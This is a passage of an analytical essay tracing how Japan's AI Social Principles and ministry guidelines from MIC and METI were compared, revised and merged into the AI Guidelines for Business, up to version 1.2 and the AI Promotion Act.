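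The council and MIC match only loosely on safety. The council wrote about the safety of society as a whole, under a principle mostly about security, while MIC wanted companies to stop machines from injuring people. They differ because they were writing for different audiences. The difference doesn't affect the invented company, but a robot maker that worked only from the seven headings might write nothing about physical injury.

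The lack of a matching developer principle on data quality is harder to defend. MIC's only principle on the quality of training data applies to users and data providers, yet developers often train the system before anyone else uses it.

Much of education is a matter for schools and governments, but the council also wanted managers and developers to understand AI and its ethics. A company that drew only on MIC's lists could overlook training its own staff. The invented company's recruiters, for example, need to know what a score means before they can sensibly disagree with it.

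Most companies could leave out the innovation principle without harm, since it is largely about research policy and regulation. Whether a company needs the fair competition principle depends on its size, though competition law applies in any case. If the invented company came to handle most job applications in Japan, it would hold data that no rival could match, and MIC's lists would not prompt it to consider this. Their closest detailed points are that service providers should offer AI on fair terms and that developers should license patents essential to technical standards openly and fairly.

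The principle of collaboration between AI systems reflects MIC's responsibility for networks. The council mentioned connections between systems in its description of an AI-Ready Society, but did not make them a principle. A company whose tool does not work with other AI systems can leave the subject out of its own principles.

### What KDDI and OKI wrote

The principles of KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications group, are close to what MIC seems to have had in mind. They have nine headings, and much of the wording is the same as in MIC's two lists. KDDI merged related principles, such as controllability and human intervention, and specified whether each principle was for developers, users or data providers. It also applied fairness to developers, closing the gap in MIC's version. KDDI's fairness principle covers "individuals and groups", as MIC's August 2019 text does but its 2018 draft does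 not, so KDDI very probably worked from the finished guidelines.

KDDI took much less from the Social Principles. It has no principle on education, fair competition or innovation, and its accountability principle does not mention compensation. Its principles are also very general, listing what KDDI's developers should pay attention to but not what they do about it in any phase.

*OKI Group AI Principles* (Takeuchi and Ikada, 2019) describes a project that OKI, an electronics and telecommunications equipment maker, began in May 2019, with working groups on ethics, contracts, product quality, staff development and data. The ethics group included people from several departments and an outside expert. It studied existing principles, but its early ideas were either too similar to them or too idealistic. Other employees could read the minutes and comment on them. On 30 September, OKI adopted five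 principles: respect for human rights, explanation and transparency, dialogue and collaboration, safety and handling of data, and development of human resources.

Takeuchi and Ikada cite MIC's AI R&D Guidelines, the EU's guidelines, those of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and a statement by Fujitsu. They cite neither the Social Principles nor the AI Utilization Guidelines, which came out only seven weeks before OKI adopted its principles. OKI may still have consulted them, since its principles refer to a "human-centric society" and the one on human resources is closer to the council's principle of education than to anything in MIC's lists. But OKI started from its own code of conduct and chose what suited its business, without following the three texts in order.

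Two companies are too few to show what Japanese industry did in general. Both produced statements of principle rather than plans for each phase, although Takeuchi and Ikada wrote that OKI's working groups were still preparing a checklist and internal systems to apply its principles.

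## How the ministry guidelines were merged and the Social Principles kept

METI wrote its Governance Guidelines for companies that, like OKI in 2019, had principles but no system yet for applying them. Version 1.1 took account of public comments that METI collected until September 2021.

METI set action goals for AI businesses instead of writing another list of principles. It illustrated each goal with a hypothetical case, according to AIネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書2022* (2022), the annual report of MIC's panel. METI also gave practical examples of how a firm could assess the gap between its current practice and its goals for AI governance, the arrangements that keep the risks of AI acceptable while getting the most benefit from it. The invented company that sells hiring software could use MIC's commentary to choose a measure of fairness. Following METI, it would then set a goal, compare its current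 practice with that goal and plan how to close the gap.

### MIC reviews its own guidelines

By 2022 the AI R&D Guidelines were five years old and the AI Utilization Guidelines nearly three. The Conference toward AI Network Society decided to compare them with newer texts and with cases in which AI had gone wrong. MIC's secretariat presented a comparison with 67 foreign texts in February and one with 22 Japanese texts in April. Most of the Japanese texts came from companies, including KDDI and OKI. The figures below cover the 22 Japanese texts and the 38 foreign texts that came from governments or the EU.

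| Value | Foreign government texts (38) | Japanese texts (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, explainability | 33 | 20 |
| Fairness | 30 | 21 |
| Accountability | 24 | 20 |
| Human dignity | 23 | 17 |
| Privacy | 18 | 21 |
| Education, literacy | 5 | 14 |
| Human-centric | 3 | 5 |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 0 | 4 |

Few texts, even in Japan, mentioned human-centricity, though many more mentioned human dignity, a closely related idea. No foreign government had a principle like MIC's on collaboration between AI systems. Fourteen of the Japanese texts covered education, so KDDI's omission of it seems unusual. The secretariat's list of values did not include fair competition or innovation, so the figures cannot show whether companies adopted those two Social Principles.

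The comparison also showed that some values, such as robustness, traceability, and monitoring and audit, were not principles in MIC's guidelines. A robust system keeps working properly when conditions change or its data contain errors.

The cases of AI going wrong came from 14 reports by governments and international bodies. They ranged from fatal accidents with self-driving cars to a recruitment system at a large American technology company that rated women unfairly. The Conference concluded that its principles already covered the values involved in most of these cases, and that the difficulty was making the principles effective. Wright made much the same criticism of the Social Principles a year later, but the Conference's members had written principles themselves. The Conference also noted that, three years after the Social Principles, only some Japanese companies and associations had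 published their own principles.

In a footnote, MIC's Conference wrote that both of its guidelines used "accountability" mainly to mean a duty to explain, whereas some foreign texts also included redress after an accident. This is hard to reconcile with the Conference's own 2019 definition, which included compensation. Companies could overlook that part of the definition if the drafters themselves could.

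The Conference ended the review with four groups of questions:

- Should it add principles such as robustness and traceability, even though it had always wanted to keep the number of principles low?
- Should it change the status or names of the guidelines? The AI R&D Guidelines were still officially a draft for international discussion.
- Should it merge the two guidelines? AI had become easier to develop, some people used it without knowing, and the line between developing and using it had blurred.
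- How could it make the principles effective, for example with checklists or certification, and how should Japan respond to the EU's proposed AI law?

One member thought the AI R&D Guidelines had largely played their historical role. Another wanted as few principles as possible, so that the discussion could move on to how companies build them into their governance. A third suggested stating clearly that MIC's text came under the Social Principles and limiting it to what was distinctive. The Conference wrote that any revision had to take into account that its guidelines gave concrete form to the Social Principles. It was considering revisions to MIC's two guidelines, not a merger with METI's.

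### From three guidelines to one

The wider merger began with the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory body led by Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo. On 26 May 2023, the council said in a tentative summary of AI issues that Japan needed to discuss revising its guidelines because of the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or program code. MIC and METI took on the work together, according to METI's press release *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). METI set up an expert group led by Toshiya Watanabe, also of the University of Tokyo, and MIC used the Conference, still chaired by Osamu Sudoh.

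The two panels met separately at first. The ministries sought views from about 100 experts, including company representatives, researchers and consumer groups. They submitted a draft to the AI Strategy Council's seventh meeting and invited public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024. The panels discussed the results at a joint meeting on 14 March, and the ministries issued version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April.

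Officials gave three main reasons for the new text. Generative AI had brought new risks, such as disinformation and intellectual property infringement. Japan's guidance also had to keep up with international rules, including those of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had started under Japan's chairmanship in 2023. Finally, the ministries wanted guidance that was well organised and easy for a wide range of businesses to use.

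The press release, the preface to the guidelines and MIC and METI's *Outline of the draft "AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024) do not list overlaps or contradictions among the old guidelines as a reason for the merger. In the outline, the ministries promised consistency with the earlier texts, which gives little reason to think they saw those texts as inconsistent. The best evidence that the old guidelines overlapped and contradicted one another is that the Conference raised the question of merging its own two guidelines in 2022, but it did so because of changes in how people develop and use AI, not because of contradictions between them.

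Overlap probably still played a part. A firm that develops, sells and uses AI can work more easily with one text than with three, and "ease of use" may be a polite way of saying so. But the overlap already existed in 2022, and generative AI prompted the ministries to act in 2023.

### How seven principles became ten

The ministries took the seven Social Principles as their base. They split the single principle of fairness, accountability and transparency into three and added safety, making ten principles. The table matches each of the ten with the older texts by subject.

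| AI Guidelines for Business | Social Principles | MIC's principles on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-centric | Separate principle | Human dignity and individual autonomy; user assistance |
| 2. Safety | Part of security | Safety; controllability; proper utilization; data quality |
| 3. Fairness | Part of a combined principle | Fairness; part of ethics |
| 4. Privacy protection | Separate principle | Privacy |
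| 5. Ensuring security | Separate principle | Security |
| 6. Transparency | Part of a combined principle | Transparency |
| 7. Accountability | Part of a combined principle | Accountability |
| 8. Education and literacy | Separate principle | Part of proper utilization |
| 9. Ensuring fair competition | Separate principle | None |
| 10. Innovation | Separate principle | Collaboration between AI systems |

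The first seven are for each business to work on. The ministries only "expect" businesses to pursue the last three, in cooperation with society. The division is sensible because no single company can keep a market competitive or educate the public. But it also puts staff training among the weaker expectations, even though a company can train its own staff without outside help.

Dignity and user assistance are now points under the human-centric principle, along with newer subjects such as disinformation and the manipulation of people's decisions or emotions. Proper utilization and data quality (適正学習, literally "proper learning") come under safety. Data quality is an odd fit there, because poor data can lead to unfair decisions without endangering anyone. Data quality and fairness now apply to developers too, which closes two gaps in MIC's lists.

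The merged guidelines also include several of the values that the Conference had found missing in 2022, though not as separate principles. Robustness and monitoring appear under safety, and traceability appears under accountability. MIC's principle of collaboration between AI systems is no longer separate and is now mostly a point about interoperability under innovation.

The ministries settled the old confusion over accountability in the draft they compiled from the work of AIネットワーク社会推進会議 and METI's expert group. They put disclosing information under transparency and used アカウンタビリティ (accountability) to mean taking factual and legal responsibility for AI and making the arrangements this requires. Under the draft, a business should name the person responsible, settle who answers for what through contracts or other commitments, give people a way to report errors where necessary, and decide in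 advance what to do if it harms someone's interests. These steps would help a rejected job applicant more than a promise of explanations, although the draft principle does not mention compensation.

Under its transparency principle, the draft lists what to tell people, starting with the fact that AI is in use, as in the Social Principles. The ministries left out MIC's exception for AI that only supplies analysis to a human decision-maker, but they limited the whole duty to what is reasonable.

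Human intervention, which the Cabinet Office's council had rejected, now appears under fairness in the merged guidelines, which advise businesses to consider involving a person rather than letting AI decide alone.

The draft covers fair competition least. It has one sentence on the principle, which expects businesses to help maintain a fair competitive environment, and this is the only principle without detailed points. The draft also leaves out the council's warnings about dominant countries and companies and the government's duty to carry out regulatory reform. These omissions are understandable in guidelines for businesses, but anyone interested in those subjects still has to read the Social Principles.

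In the rest of the document, much of the detail on the ten principles and on each type of business comes from MIC's guidelines. A section on building AI governance is based on METI's Governance Guidelines. An appendix has practical examples and a checklist, which the Social Principles never had.

### Who and what the merged text covers

The ministries still did not define AI in general, citing the Social Principles' view that no established definition exists. For practical purposes, they defined an AI system as one that includes software able to operate with some degree of autonomy and to learn while in use. This definition is closer to MIC's old one than to the council's broad description, but it leaves out MIC's condition about networks. A hand-written scoring formula would probably still not count as an AI system.

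There are now three business roles:

- An AI developer builds AI systems, which includes collecting data and training models.
- An AI provider builds AI systems into products or services and supplies them to others.
- An AI business user uses an AI system or service in its work.

The company that makes hiring software has all three roles. The guidelines also apply to public bodies that take on any of these roles, but not to consumers or to people affected by someone else's AI, such as job applicants. The ministries call both groups "non-business users", and businesses should try to protect them from unintended harm.

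The guidelines also do not cover data providers, to whom MIC had addressed several principles. Whoever receives the data is responsible for handling it properly. This simplifies the text but leaves a company that only sells training data without guidance of its own.

### Why the Social Principles stayed

The ministries' diagram shows the three old guidelines flowing into the AI Guidelines for Business under the label "Integration/Review", with the Social Principles standing apart as the "Foundation". The council's three values appear in the main part of the new guidelines as its "basic philosophy", in nearly the same words as in 2019. The ministries say that rapid technical progress has not changed these aims.

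The Social Principles were probably also kept because two ministries could hardly abolish or rewrite a text that a body in the Cabinet had adopted. A guide for businesses also could not have replaced a text meant mainly for lawmakers and officials.

In the AI Guidelines for Business, however, the ministries restated the council's values more or less intact but reworked its seven principles into a new arrangement. In reworking them, they also drew on the OECD's and other foreign principles.

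The ministries also changed how they described the purpose of the Social Principles. In the draft, it was to stop people from using AI wrongly. In MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025), the English translation of the first update, it was to enable society to accept AI and use it appropriately. The later version is closer to the council's idea of an "AI-Ready Society".

Companies are still supposed to write their own R&D and Utilization Principles. In the January 2024 outline, the ministries labelled the three old guidelines as corresponding to these principles, which suggested that MIC and METI had already written them for companies. Version 1.1 more carefully labels the guidelines as reference material for establishing such principles.

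### Version 1.2 and the AI Promotion Act

The ministries intended the AI Guidelines for Business as a "living document". They released version 1.1 in March 2025. The Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議) and METI's study group produced version 1.2, which followed on 31 March 2026. The ten principles remained in both updates.

The main additions in version 1.2 concern AI agents, which act autonomously to reach a goal, and "physical AI", which senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors or other machinery. The ministries explained the changes in slides dated 12 March 2026, using comments from members of AIネットワーク社会推進会議 and METI's group. Under this version, providers should give agents only the permissions they need and build in a way for people to intervene. Developers should bear in mind that when a language model gives reasons for a decision, it generates plausible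 reasons rather than describing how it reached the decision. This is a serious problem for the hiring-software company, because recruiters might mistake these reasons for a real explanation of a score.

The ministries also clarified the business roles. A company that further trains a model and then supplies it to others is both a developer and a provider. They reclassified discriminatory output from a technical risk to an ethical and legal one, because technology alone does not determine whether a result is discriminatory.

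All this has made the guidelines longer, although they were supposed to be easier to use than their predecessors. Panel members worried about small businesses and local governments that were only starting to set up AI governance, so METI prepared a guide to using the guidelines and MIC prepared a chatbot that answers questions about them.

Meanwhile, Japan enacted the AI Promotion Act in mid-2025 to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The Act took full effect that September. Under Article 13, the AI Strategy Headquarters, a Cabinet-level body, adopted a guideline on 19 December 2025 to encourage everyone involved with AI to take voluntary steps towards developing and using it properly. The government adopted its second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026.

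Central and ministry guidance therefore run in parallel again. The Article 13 guideline is for everyone involved with AI, and the AI Guidelines for Business are for those who develop, provide or use it in their work. Both are voluntary. The guidance is less confusing than in 2019 because MIC and METI now share one text, but other official documents have been added. The Consumer Affairs Agency published a handbook for consumers in 2024. In 2025 the government issued a guideline on how its own departments should buy and use generative AI, and an updated guidebook for local governments. These have separate audiences, so they are less likely to confuse a company than the three old guidelines were.

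In version 1.2, the ministries still name the Social Principles as the basis of their ten principles. They mention the Act in the preface and the Article 13 guideline in a footnote to the preface, but do not explain how that guideline relates to the Social Principles. The guideline is a newer central government text on the proper use of AI and, unlike the Social Principles, has a statutory basis.
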